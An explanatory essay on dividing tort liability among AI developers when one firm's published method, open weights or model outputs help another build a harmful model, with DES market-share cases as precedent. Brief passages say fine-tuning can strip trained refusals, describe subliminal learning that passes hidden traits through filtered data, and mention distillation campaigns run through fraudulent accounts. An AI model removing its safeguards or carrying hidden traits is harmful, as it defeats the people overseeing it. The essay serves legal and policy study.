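# Dividing liability when one AI developer's work makes another's dangerous model possible

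## What is being divided, and among whom?

When one company's AI model causes a great loss, other companies may have contributed to the danger through a training method they published, a model they gave away, or answers their own model produced. The damages are the money a court orders for the loss. Somebody has to decide which of the companies, including the maker of the harmful model and the developers whose earlier work went into it, must pay the victims and how much each should pay.

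In the United States this is mostly a matter for tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that judges make most tort law case by case, that each state has its own version, and that it already covers AI companies because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. A company that breaks that duty is negligent. For a few activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, courts impose strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took every precaution. Courts have only begun to apply these rules to general-purpose AI. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the first major batch of suits to the last few years, including prominent ones over chatbots and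 users' suicides.

### Models, and what passes between their makers

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, a vast array of numbers set by training. In Ramakrishnan's account, the developer starts with more or less random weights, feeds the model the beginning of a sentence, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. The developer repeats this over much of the text on the internet. Further training enables the model to follow instructions, write software or operate a computer.

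Whoever holds a model's weights can run and alter it, so it matters how a company releases the model. With a closed model, the weights stay on machines the company controls. Customers send questions over the internet and receive answers, and the company can keep logs and cut a customer off. In an open-weight release, the company publishes the weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify them, and the company cannot take them back.

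Published weights are the most direct route by which one developer's work reaches another. A second developer who has the weights, even stolen ones, can skip the expensive first stage of training and go straight to fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Fine-tuning can add skills, and can also remove a model's trained refusal to help with, say, chemical weapons while leaving most of its abilities in place.

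A developer can also build on a rival's closed model through its outputs, by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers, without seeing the rival's weights. This is called distillation, and engineers call the model that answers the teacher and the model that learns the student. Training on text written by models is common practice (Ramakrishnan notes that such synthetic data played a large role in some recent models), but a company that sells access to its model may forbid customers to train their own models on its answers.

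Another kind of contribution is a published method for designing or training a model. People devise these methods by hand, and anyone with enough computing power can use them after reading the paper. In one such method, a model generates many attempts at problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Ramakrishnan credits it with most of the recent gains in coding and mathematics. Another example is the transformer, the design that most frontier models use to arrange their weights. Most frontier developers therefore rely on its inventors' work, so any rule for sharing liability has to include a limit that keeps those inventors from being sued every time such a model causes harm.

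A capability spillover is a gain in what one developer's model can do that comes from another developer's work. A derived model is one built from another model's weights or trained on its outputs. A successor model is any later model that builds on an earlier one, even if its maker only read a paper about the earlier one. A model's lineage is the record of which earlier models and methods went into it.

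### Cause and payment in tort law

Before a court divides liability, it has to find that a defendant caused the harm. The usual test of factual cause is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that enabled an attacker to strike critical infrastructure when she could not otherwise have done so. In a negligence case, the victim must also tie the injury to the careless part of the defendant's conduct, so showing that the company built the model and that the model did damage is not enough.

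Every event has a long chain of but-for causes. Proximate cause limits liability to causes that are not too remote, and courts usually draw the line at harm the defendant could have foreseen. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to excuse a company when a third party misused its product in an unforeseeable way, though foreseeability is in practice a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept". *Acting with AI* (2026) is more critical, arguing that nobody can predict which wrong answer a model will give or which steps it will take, so proximate cause becomes a legal fiction that courts apply after the fact. That seems too strong for large-scale misuse. A company can foresee the kind of attack without foreseeing its exact path, and several AI companies have publicly acknowledged that serious misuse could happen.

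If several defendants pass both tests, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole loss from any one of them, though never more than the whole in total. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* describes the alternative, several-only liability, where each defendant pays only its own share. Courts traditionally use the joint rule when several people's choices produced a harm that nobody can cleanly divide, which describes most AI supply chains well. Not every state always applies it, however. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors in AI cases, lists Nevada and Oregon as states that generally limit negligent defendants to proportionate shares but keep the joint rule for certain environmental harms.

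Under joint and several liability, a defendant who has paid all the damages can bring a contribution claim, a suit to recover their shares from the other responsible parties. LSD.law's legal dictionary entry, *joint and several liability*, describes this as the usual next step. If one of those parties is bankrupt, the defendants who can still pay bear its share. Under several-only liability, the victim bears that loss instead.

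Market-share liability applies when a victim cannot identify which manufacturer made the product that injured them. It lets the victim recover a share of the loss from each manufacturer that might have made the product. The best-known cases concern DES, a drug that many companies sold in chemically identical form. Courts have insisted that the products be "fungible", or interchangeable. Most products are not, so *Beyond Market Share Liability* describes the rule as reaching very few of them. Some states reject it outright, and Georgia has barred it by statute, as the law firm Reed Smith records in *the continuing demise of market share liability*.

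### Four invented firms

The rest of the discussion uses one hypothetical case. In year 0, firm A publishes a training method and sells access to a closed model. In year 2, firm B uses A's method to train its own model and releases the weights openly. In year 3, firm C downloads B's weights, fine-tunes them on outputs taken from A's model in violation of A's terms of use, and releases the result. In year 4, someone uses C's model to cause a loss of $100 billion. Firm D sells a rival model that has no connection to these events.

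| Firm | Part in the events | Market share in year 2 | Market share in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Published the method; its model's outputs went into C's model | 70% | 50% |
| B | Released the weights that C modified | 20% | 10% |
| C | Made the model that did the harm | 0% | 15% |
| D | None | 10% | 25% |

C's model is derived from both B's weights and A's outputs. B's model is a successor to A's work but not a derived model, because B used only A's method. C also used that method indirectly, because B had trained its weights with it.

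The test of factual cause has different results for different firms. Without B's release, C could not have fine-tuned B's weights, though it might have found another open model. A's publication is harder to judge. If some other laboratory would have published the same method a year later, A made the harm possible sooner, but it would have become possible anyway. Acceleration is how much sooner a capability arrived because of a given contribution. D caused none of the harm, and on ordinary principles no victim could recover damages from it.

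If a court held A, B and C jointly and severally liable, the victims could claim the full 100 billion dollars from A alone, and A would then have to bring contribution claims against B and C. If C could pay only 5 billion, A and B would have to cover the rest of C's share. With a loss this large, even A might run out of money. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a court cannot extract more than a company has, however it divides liability.

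Dividing liability by market share would give a very different result. A contemporaneous share is a firm's share of the market on one chosen date. With a loss of 100 billion dollars, each percentage point adds 1 billion to what a firm owes. Under the year 4 shares, A would pay 50 billion, D 25 billion, C 15 billion and B 10 billion. Under the year 2 shares, A would pay 70 billion, B 20 billion and D 10 billion, while C, whose model did the damage, would pay nothing. D had no part in the loss but would pay under either year's shares, and it would pay more under the year 4 shares only because its share of the market had grown.

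The other basis for shares is cumulative contribution, meaning everything a firm added over time to the capability that did the harm. D's share on that basis is zero. The shares of A, B and C are much less obvious because their contributions overlap. The outputs C took from A were useful partly because C had B's weights to train on them, and B's weights were as good as they were partly because of A's method.

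### An unidentified maker, and a known maker who built on others

The odd results for C and D come from applying a rule to a problem it was not made for. Change one fact in the example and the rule looks more sensible. Investigators establish that an AI model carried out the attack in year 4 but cannot tell which one. This could easily happen. Ramakrishnan observes that a company serving a model from its own machines can log how people use it, whereas victims of an attack with an open-weight model will often struggle to show which model the attacker ran. (He adds that this rewards companies for choosing the riskier kind of release.)

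In that version D belongs among the possible defendants, because the attacker may have used D's model. A firm's market share serves as a rough proxy for the chance that it made the harmful copy, and without some such proxy the victims recover nothing. Market share is still a poor proxy here, because AI models differ from one another far more than chemically identical pills do, and an attacker probably chooses a model more for whether it can do the job than for how well it sells. But the victims face at least the same kind of difficulty as the DES plaintiffs, who could not identify which company made the pills that caused the harm.

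In the example as first described, everyone knows that C made the model. The dispute is about how much of the model's ability to do harm came from B's weights and from A's method and outputs. Sales figures are not evidence of this. C's 15 per cent of the market in year 4 reflects how many customers it had, and would be the same whether C had done nine tenths of the technical work or almost none.

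Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, treats this as one of four gaps in the existing law. His example is a chain in which one company provides the training data, another trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it, after which a user causes harm. Each company is easy to identify, but its proportional contribution is hard to prove. He also cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a suicide linked to a chatbot. Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed foundational technology while knowing the risks, although it took no direct part in deploying the chatbot. Nobody disputed whose chatbot it was, but the court was ruling on motions to dismiss, so Google's responsibility, let alone its share, was still undecided.

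The two difficulties can occur together. Victims might be unable to tell which of a dozen fine-tuned versions of B's model an attacker used, and a court that identified one or more likely makers would still have to work out how much A's and B's work contributed to each maker's model. But courts devised market-share liability for victims who cannot name the manufacturer, and a spillover between developers does not by itself hide who made the later model. In most cases, victims can name and sue that maker, even though its model contains other firms' work.

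## How does one developer's work make another developer's model more capable?

In the worked example, C's model draws on B's weights, A's outputs and, through B, A's published method. Each saves the later developer a different part of the work, and outsiders can measure some of these savings much better than others.

### Starting from released weights

A developer who downloads a model avoids most of the computation needed to train one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Williams and colleagues report that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent as much computation as the original training. At that rate, a second developer could adapt DeepSeek-V3.2 with fewer than 4.2 × 10²² operations.

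Even this comparison understates the saving, because the final training run is only part of a developer's spending. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final runs. A developer that downloads the finished weights skips the failed experiments as well as the final run.

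Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) give the formula in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In slightly different letters, it is *W* = *W*₀ + *s* × *U* × *V*, where *W*₀ is one of the original model's tables of weights. The developer leaves *W*₀ unchanged and trains only *U* and *V*, two much thinner tables whose product, scaled by a fixed number *s*, corrects it. Suppose *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. If *U* has eight columns and *V* has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4 per cent as many. If C fine-tuned B's model this way, C's model would be B's model plus a small correction.

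A small change can make a model much more dangerous. Williams and colleagues note that a developer can add abilities or weaken safety features by accident. A company that trains a model to find flaws in its own software, for example, also makes the model more useful to people who attack other companies' software. The original developer cannot foresee every modification, and the second developer may know too little about the underlying model to notice the risk it has added.

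Once the weights are public, the main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a report by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. When AISI tested two recent Chinese open-weight models, their safeguards barely interfered with the tests.

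A rule that divides liability by contribution to capability would have to count making an existing ability available, as well as adding a new one. Suppose C only removed the refusals from B's model. C would have added no new ability, so a rule that counted only added ability would give C no share of the liability, even if the attacker could not have used the model until C altered it.

Fine-tuning also makes it hard to separate one firm's work from another's. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, draw a model's history as a diagram, with an arrow from each model or dataset to whatever someone built from it. In their formal account, two different sequences of building steps can produce models that behave identically, so a model's behaviour alone is not enough to establish who contributed what.

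They also found that making a base model satisfy certain standards of fairness changed the trade-off between fairness and performance for the developer who fine-tuned it. A developer usually knows which models it used directly but not always what went into those models. If B had quietly trained on A's outputs as well, C might never have found out.

### Learning from another model's answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose that after "the patient should take" a teacher model gives "two" a probability of 60 per cent, "one" 30 per cent and everything else 10 per cent. In distillation as Hinton, Vinyals and Dean defined it in 2015, a student model is trained to match all these probabilities. The usual measure of the mismatch is the sum, over all tokens, of *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*),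 where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* the student's. A perfect match scores zero, and a student that gave the same three options 40, 40 and 20 per cent would score about 0.09.

A rival cannot do this with a closed model, because companies that sell access do not share the full probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He adds that "distillation" now usually means training on the text a stronger model wrote. The student's training data then shows only that the teacher chose "two". In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) call training on the probabilities soft-label distillation and training on the text hard-label distillation. When they passed preferences between small models, the soft-label version gave more consistent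 results with less training.

Hard-label distillation begins with a large set of questions or tasks, which is often the hardest thing to get. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* puts a typical set at about a million. The developer collects the teacher's answers, with the reasoning behind them if possible, and fine-tunes the student to reproduce them. Lambert thinks the answers would be very hard to train on without that reasoning. The developer then filters and generates more data, and goes on to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error.

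DeepSeek's distillation of its own reasoning model, R1, gives some idea of how much a student model can gain. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, roughly 4 billion tokens in total, to train versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH (a set of competition maths problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

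| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, medium | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

These students resemble C's model because each combines one company's weights with another company's outputs. The scores show how close the students came to the teacher, but they also reflect Alibaba's earlier training, so DeepSeek's contribution is not the whole score. The smallest student reaches most of the teacher's score on MATH but well under half of it on AIME, so the estimate of how much capability was transferred also depends on the test.

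Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing needed for broadly similar ability severalfold. It calls the evidence patchy and doubts that the saving reaches tenfold. Distilled models often do worse at recalling facts, and developers may have tuned them to do well on particular tests.

Reinforcement learning further limits distillation, because the student has to learn from its own attempts. A rival's answers can help it start but cannot replace that practice, and Lambert notes that generating the attempts takes most of the computing. Some teachers make a student worse, for reasons researchers cannot always predict. The best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model, so C might have gained less from A's best model than from a weaker one.

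### The allegations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, which mostly sought skill at writing software and using tools with little supervision. It attributes over 3.4 million, covering reasoning, coding, data analysis and operating a computer, to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which would supply the scores that reinforcement learning needs.

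The counts come from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and its post defends limits on chip exports. In some cases it cited corroboration from industry partners. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI made similar complaints about DeepSeek to a congressional committee, and that Google described attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. The article favours sanctions but concedes that outsiders would find it difficult to measure how much any one campaign improved the resulting models.

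Lambert estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The comparable dataset for Olmo 3 held 20 billion, so this was enough text to meaningfully improve a model's later training. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for its next big model. On the same assumptions, they total 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, not far below the 4 billion that DeepSeek used to make Qwen models good at mathematics. Lambert is probably right about a large model that DeepSeek was training mainly in other ways, but the same text could change a small model a great deal.

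Anthropic also says that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If so, MiniMax plainly valued the new model's answers, but this doesn't show how they affected MiniMax's own model.

Reuters later reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for a November 2026 report on distillation in China, published in Khaleej Times as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters reported that distillation can preserve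 selected skills in smaller, cheaper models, but cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they made no firm commitments. Many American developers agree that distillation is standard, including Anthropic, whose own post calls it legitimate and widely used. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* reports that Nvidia distilled much of its recent Nemotron line from Chinese open-weight models and that Olmo learned from a mixture of open and closed models. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered "Partly." Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation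 attacks* (2026) relays a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

Lambert objects to calling all of this an attack. He would reserve that language for abuse of a company's systems, such as extracting reasoning the company chose to hide. Dividing damages requires separating misconduct from technical contribution. C's breach of A's terms of use may affect how much a court blames C, but it doesn't change how much A's outputs improved C's model.

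Sources disagree about how much distillation helps. A US official told Reuters that the US government regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, citing engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other factors. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that training on a leading model's answers gives a useful start in reasoning, but that Chinese laboratories would not slow down much without it. Lambert expects distillation's contribution to keep shrinking as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final ability.

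The sceptics have the better technical argument about the newest models, since everyone agrees that these need extensive reinforcement learning of their own. But distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where it has little data, so a court that asked about one dangerous skill might find that A contributed a lot to it, even if A's outputs had done little for C's model overall.

### Traits that nobody chose to pass on

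A student model may also pick up traits that nobody can see in the teacher's answers. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the procedure Nief and colleagues describe, the experimenter tells a teacher model that it loves cats, then asks it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. The experimenter discards every answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tunes a student on the rest, without showing it the instruction about cats. The student sometimes says cats when asked for its favourite animal.

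Cloud and colleagues found no such effect between models that started training from different random weights. Their mathematical explanation is that when teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs tends to move it towards the teacher overall, even when the outputs have nothing to do with the trait.

Later experiments disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended heavily on the width of the thin LoRA tables. Before fine-tuning, their student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of answers about favourite animals. After fine-tuning, the figure was 50.4 per cent with tables 32 columns wide and 10.3 per cent with 512 columns. When the test omitted the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training, even the best setting produced only 12.9 per cent. They saw no effect when they retrained every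 weight, and concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA.

Tang and colleagues did get the effect while retraining every weight, though in a far smaller model. They also found that it could pass between different models, but much more weakly. They compared each student's preference with those of control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students had a stronger preference than every control, and the preference of those students typically rose by 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had read their training text in a different order, only 19 per cent did, and the typical rise was 0.8 points.

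*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between the OLMo and Qwen families in either direction. Harmful behaviour seems less confined to a single family. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that it transferred most readily when the data came from the teacher's own model family, but that a substantial amount also transferred when other models generated the data.

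*Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect from preferences to a learned skill. The experimenters taught a teacher model to perform a numerical mapping and removed every example that contained digits or words from the task. A student trained on the remaining, apparently unrelated text still partly learned the mapping. The student did not learn it when it saw only the teacher's chosen words and not the full probabilities. A developer who holds a model's weights can compute those probabilities, but a customer of a closed model usually cannot.

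In the worked example, A's hidden traits would therefore pass weakly to C's model, if at all, because C was training B's weights. Answers from B's own model would be a likelier source of hidden traits. These experiments mostly concern favourite animals, and it would be rash to extend their results to the ability to attack a power grid. But they do weaken one defence that A might raise, because proof that A's outputs never mentioned attacks would not by itself show that those outputs contributed nothing to the model's ability to carry one out.

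### Copying a method

Reasoning models are a recent example of how a method spreads. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and published little about how it was trained. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and a paper describing its training method.

The core of that recipe is a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If 4 of 16 answers are right and a right answer scores 1, the average is 0.25. Each right answer then counts as 0.75 above average and each wrong one as 0.25 below. (In practice the differences are also scaled by how much the scores vary.)

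Lambert now describes extensive reinforcement learning as a normal part of reaching the level of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, two leading Chinese open-weight models.

Yet R1 shows that a method can spread before anyone publishes it. According to Epoch AI, several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less computing. Epoch estimates 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and offers a speculative figure ten times higher for o1. It compares this quick replication to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has done something, the others know it is possible and put effort into repeating it. Epoch also reports a rumour that Anthropic built its own version within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

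AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an older case with clearer measurements. Within seven months of its unveiling, a small academic team that knew its general design but not the details built a rival, RoseTTAFold. On one measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 per cent against AlphaFold 2's 90.2, and it may have used about half the computing. DeepMind published its full method on the same day the academic team published its own, so DeepMind's paper cannot explain the team's success. The demonstration that AlphaFold 2 worked and the outline of its design apparently accounted for much of that success.

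In the worked example, A's publication is only one of the things A did that could have helped B. If A had kept the method secret but sold a model that visibly relied on it, B might have worked out enough to follow. The extra help from publishing is whatever B gained beyond that, and it could be small.

Copying can be fast without accounting for most of a rival's progress. Epoch argues that laboratories that follow others still spend so much on experiments because copying does not remove the cost of finding out what works. As a rough guide to the size of spillovers between firms, it cites an estimate from outside AI that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent when other companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent. Because the estimate measures market value, it is hard to convert into a share of a firm's technical progress.

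Methods also spread in both directions. Large American laboratories read papers from smaller ones, including DeepSeek, and researchers move between them. So real firms rarely resemble D, which in the example has no connection with the others' work.

### How quickly rivals catch up

One measure of the combined effect of all three routes is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Epoch AI, which averages many tests into a single index, estimated in October 2025 that the typical delay was three months. Its *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, gives a delay of four months for the period since January 2026, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

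The delay is longer for cyberattacks. AISI found that open-weight models released from January to September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months, and that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in 2026, trailed by 4 to 7. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks, and they have no defenders fighting back. In October 2026, Epoch's cyber index put GLM-5.3, a later version, 6 to 7 months behind.

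These figures may be too favorable to open models. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Lambert similarly thinks that Chinese laboratories' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer than they are.

A lag of months can also mean a large gap in ability when the leading models are improving fast. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. After a joint British and American test, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported the same pattern for Kimi K3, which had overtaken GLM-5.2. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in ability ever in two closed models from April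 2026, and it does not claim that open models will match them within a few months.

A model less capable than the leading ones can still do damage. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

Even a precise measurement of the lag between models doesn't show what caused it. Open models might follow closed ones by four months because their developers distil the closed models, read the same papers, hire from the same companies or reach the same ideas with somewhat less computing. Dates can sometimes rule out an explanation. For example, Lambert points out that Claude Fable 5 appeared too late to have been a significant teacher for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. But dates that are consistent with copying are weak evidence that it occurred, and weaker evidence of how much it mattered.

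Even if copying were the only cause, the lag would not measure acceleration, which is what a court would want to know. A published its method in year 0 and B released its model in year 2, a lag of two years. If another laboratory would have published the same method in year 1, and B would still have needed two years to use it, A made B's model arrive one year sooner. If nobody else would have found the method until year 6, and B would again have needed two years, the observed lag is the same but A made the model arrive six years sooner.

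## How do market-share and risk-contribution rules decide which year's market counts?

Under market-share liability, the relevant market is usually the one that existed when the victim received the product, because the courts that devised the rule needed to know which companies could have sold a particular product to a particular person. That is a narrower problem than acceleration, which concerns who made a danger possible sooner. The victim may receive the product years after someone first developed it and decades before the injury appears. Wisconsin also lets juries consider what each company did earlier, and New York doesn't tie the market to the individual victim.

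### Why the daughters could not name a maker

DES (diethylstilbestrol) is a synthetic version of the hormone estrogen. British researchers created it in the late 1930s and never patented it, so any company could use the formula. From 1947 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed companies to sell it to prevent miscarriages, and by 1952 new makers no longer had to apply for approval. In 1971 researchers linked the drug to vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who took it while pregnant, and the FDA ended its use in pregnancy.

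Therese Collins brought one of the leading cases, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *Collins v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1984). Her mother took DES in 1957 and thought she remembered a little white pill, but not where she had bought it. In 1975, when Collins was 17, a surgeon removed her uterus and part of her vagina because of cancer. By then it was practically impossible to find out who had made the pills. Every maker used the same chemical formula, and most of the pills had no distinctive marks. Pharmacists often filled prescriptions from whatever they had in stock, even when the doctor had named a brand. As many as 300 companies may have sold the drug over 24 years, and according to the defendants' evidence, at least 120 sold the relevant size in 1957 and 1958.

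Older law had two ways to hold defendants liable when a plaintiff could not show which of them caused the injury. In a 1948 California case, two hunters carelessly fired towards the plaintiff and a shot hit him in the eye. Each hunter had to prove that the shot was not his or pay for the whole injury. That was reasonably fair because one of the two had certainly done it, but a DES plaintiff might sue five companies out of 200 and leave out the one that made the drug that harmed her. The other way, concerted action, makes everyone who joins a wrongful plan liable, as in an illegal street race, but it requires at least an unspoken agreement. The drug companies had relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the majority of the Supreme Court of California called such imitation "a common practice in industry" and reasoned that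 if it counted as a joint plan, almost any manufacturer could be liable for its whole industry's defective products.

### California: the pills the mother might have taken

The California judges created a new rule instead. The daughter must sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each maker then pays a part of the damages equal to its share of the DES sold for preventing miscarriage, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

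The rule is meant to make each company pay about what it would have paid if all the records had survived. Suppose a company sold a fifth of the pills, and 1,000 daughters each have a loss of $1 million. With complete records, about 200 of the daughters could have proved that this company made their mothers' pills, and it would have paid them $200 million. Under the new rule, it pays a fifth of the damages in all 1,000 cases, which is also $200 million. The court took this reasoning from a law review article and accepted that the match would be imperfect.

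The opinion does not specify a year. The defendants objected that it would be hard to choose a period and an area, and the majority left that to be proved at trial. But the phrase about pills the mother "might have taken" suggests that the relevant period is her pregnancy. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after the plaintiff was born. The date of diagnosis would have made no sense, because by 1975, when doctors found Collins's cancer, there was no longer a lawful market in DES for pregnancy to divide.

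According to the New York Court of Appeals' *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), California's trial courts tried smaller geographic markets and took years to settle on a national one. The Supreme Court of California had to take up a separate dispute over whether 10 per cent of national sales was a substantial share. According to *Hymowitz*, that court also held in *Brown v. Superior Court* that liability is several only. If some makers are missing from the suit, the daughter therefore recovers less than her full loss.

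### New York: one national market and almost no way out

New York had nearly 500 DES cases pending, and in many of them the mother had probably taken the drug in another state. Defining a separate market for each daughter would have been unmanageable, so the New York Court of Appeals used a single national market. It admitted that this broke the link between liability and causation, because a company's share of national sales might not match the harm it did in New York, let alone its chance of having harmed a given plaintiff. The court instead based liability on the risk each company had created for the public at large.

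A company that sold DES for pregnancy cannot avoid liability by proving that its pills never reached the plaintiff's mother. It must prove that it was never in the pregnancy market. The majority thought it a mere windfall for a company to avoid paying because its pill had a memorable shape or because it supplied only certain drugstores. Liability is several only, and the court refused to increase the remaining companies' shares when some makers are absent.

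The majority chose the nation as the market but did not choose a year. Its reasoning suggests using total sales over the whole period, since the risk a company creates for the public grows with every pill it sells. On that reading, a company that entered the market in 1965 would owe something to a woman born in 1950. Judge Mollen, who dissented in part, objected to any such result, pointing out that every other court to adopt some form of collective liability for DES had let a company prove that it could not have caused the injury. He would have kept that defence and made the companies that failed to prove it jointly and severally liable.

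Using a single market saves work. A later ruling by New York's Appellate Division describes a trial court that consolidated numerous DES suits and separated out market share as one issue for all of them.

### Wisconsin: seven factors for a jury

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin thought it nearly impossible to measure market shares fairly, because records were missing and companies had come and gone. It also wanted to avoid a second "mini-trial" about sales. Under its rule, a daughter can sue a single company and has to prove only that it was at fault and sold the type of DES her mother took. The company can avoid liability by proving that it did not sell that type during the pregnancy or in the area where the mother got it. If records no longer exist, the company bears the consequences.

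Liability here is not several-only, because a company that is the only defendant may have to pay everything. But it can bring other makers into the case, and a jury then gives each a percentage. The court listed seven factors the jury may consider and allowed trial judges to add others. It did not explain whether each factor raises or lowers a maker's percentage, so the effects in the table are inferences, based partly on the court's stated wish to encourage adequate testing.

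| Factor | Likely effect on a pioneer and on a later copier |
|---|---|
| Whether the company tested DES for safety and effectiveness in pregnancy | Favours a pioneer that tested; counts against a copier that relied on others' tests |
| How far it took part in winning FDA approval for use in pregnancy | Counts against the pioneer; a company that entered after 1952 needed no approval |
| Whether its market share in the relevant area was small or large | Counts against whoever sold most, early or late |
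| Whether it took the lead or followed others in making or selling DES | Counts against the pioneer; favours the copier |
| Whether it issued warnings about the dangers | Favours any company that did |
| Whether it kept selling after it knew, or should have known, of possible hazards | Counts most against companies that sold late, when more evidence existed |
| Whether it took active steps to reduce the risk to the public | Favours any company that did |

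A pioneer that tested thoroughly, won approval and led the market would gain from the first factor but lose from two others. The DES pioneers may not have gained even from testing. When companies applied to sell the drug for use in pregnancy in 1947 and 1948, most or all relied on published studies by independent researchers, so a company could win approval without testing the drug for that use itself.

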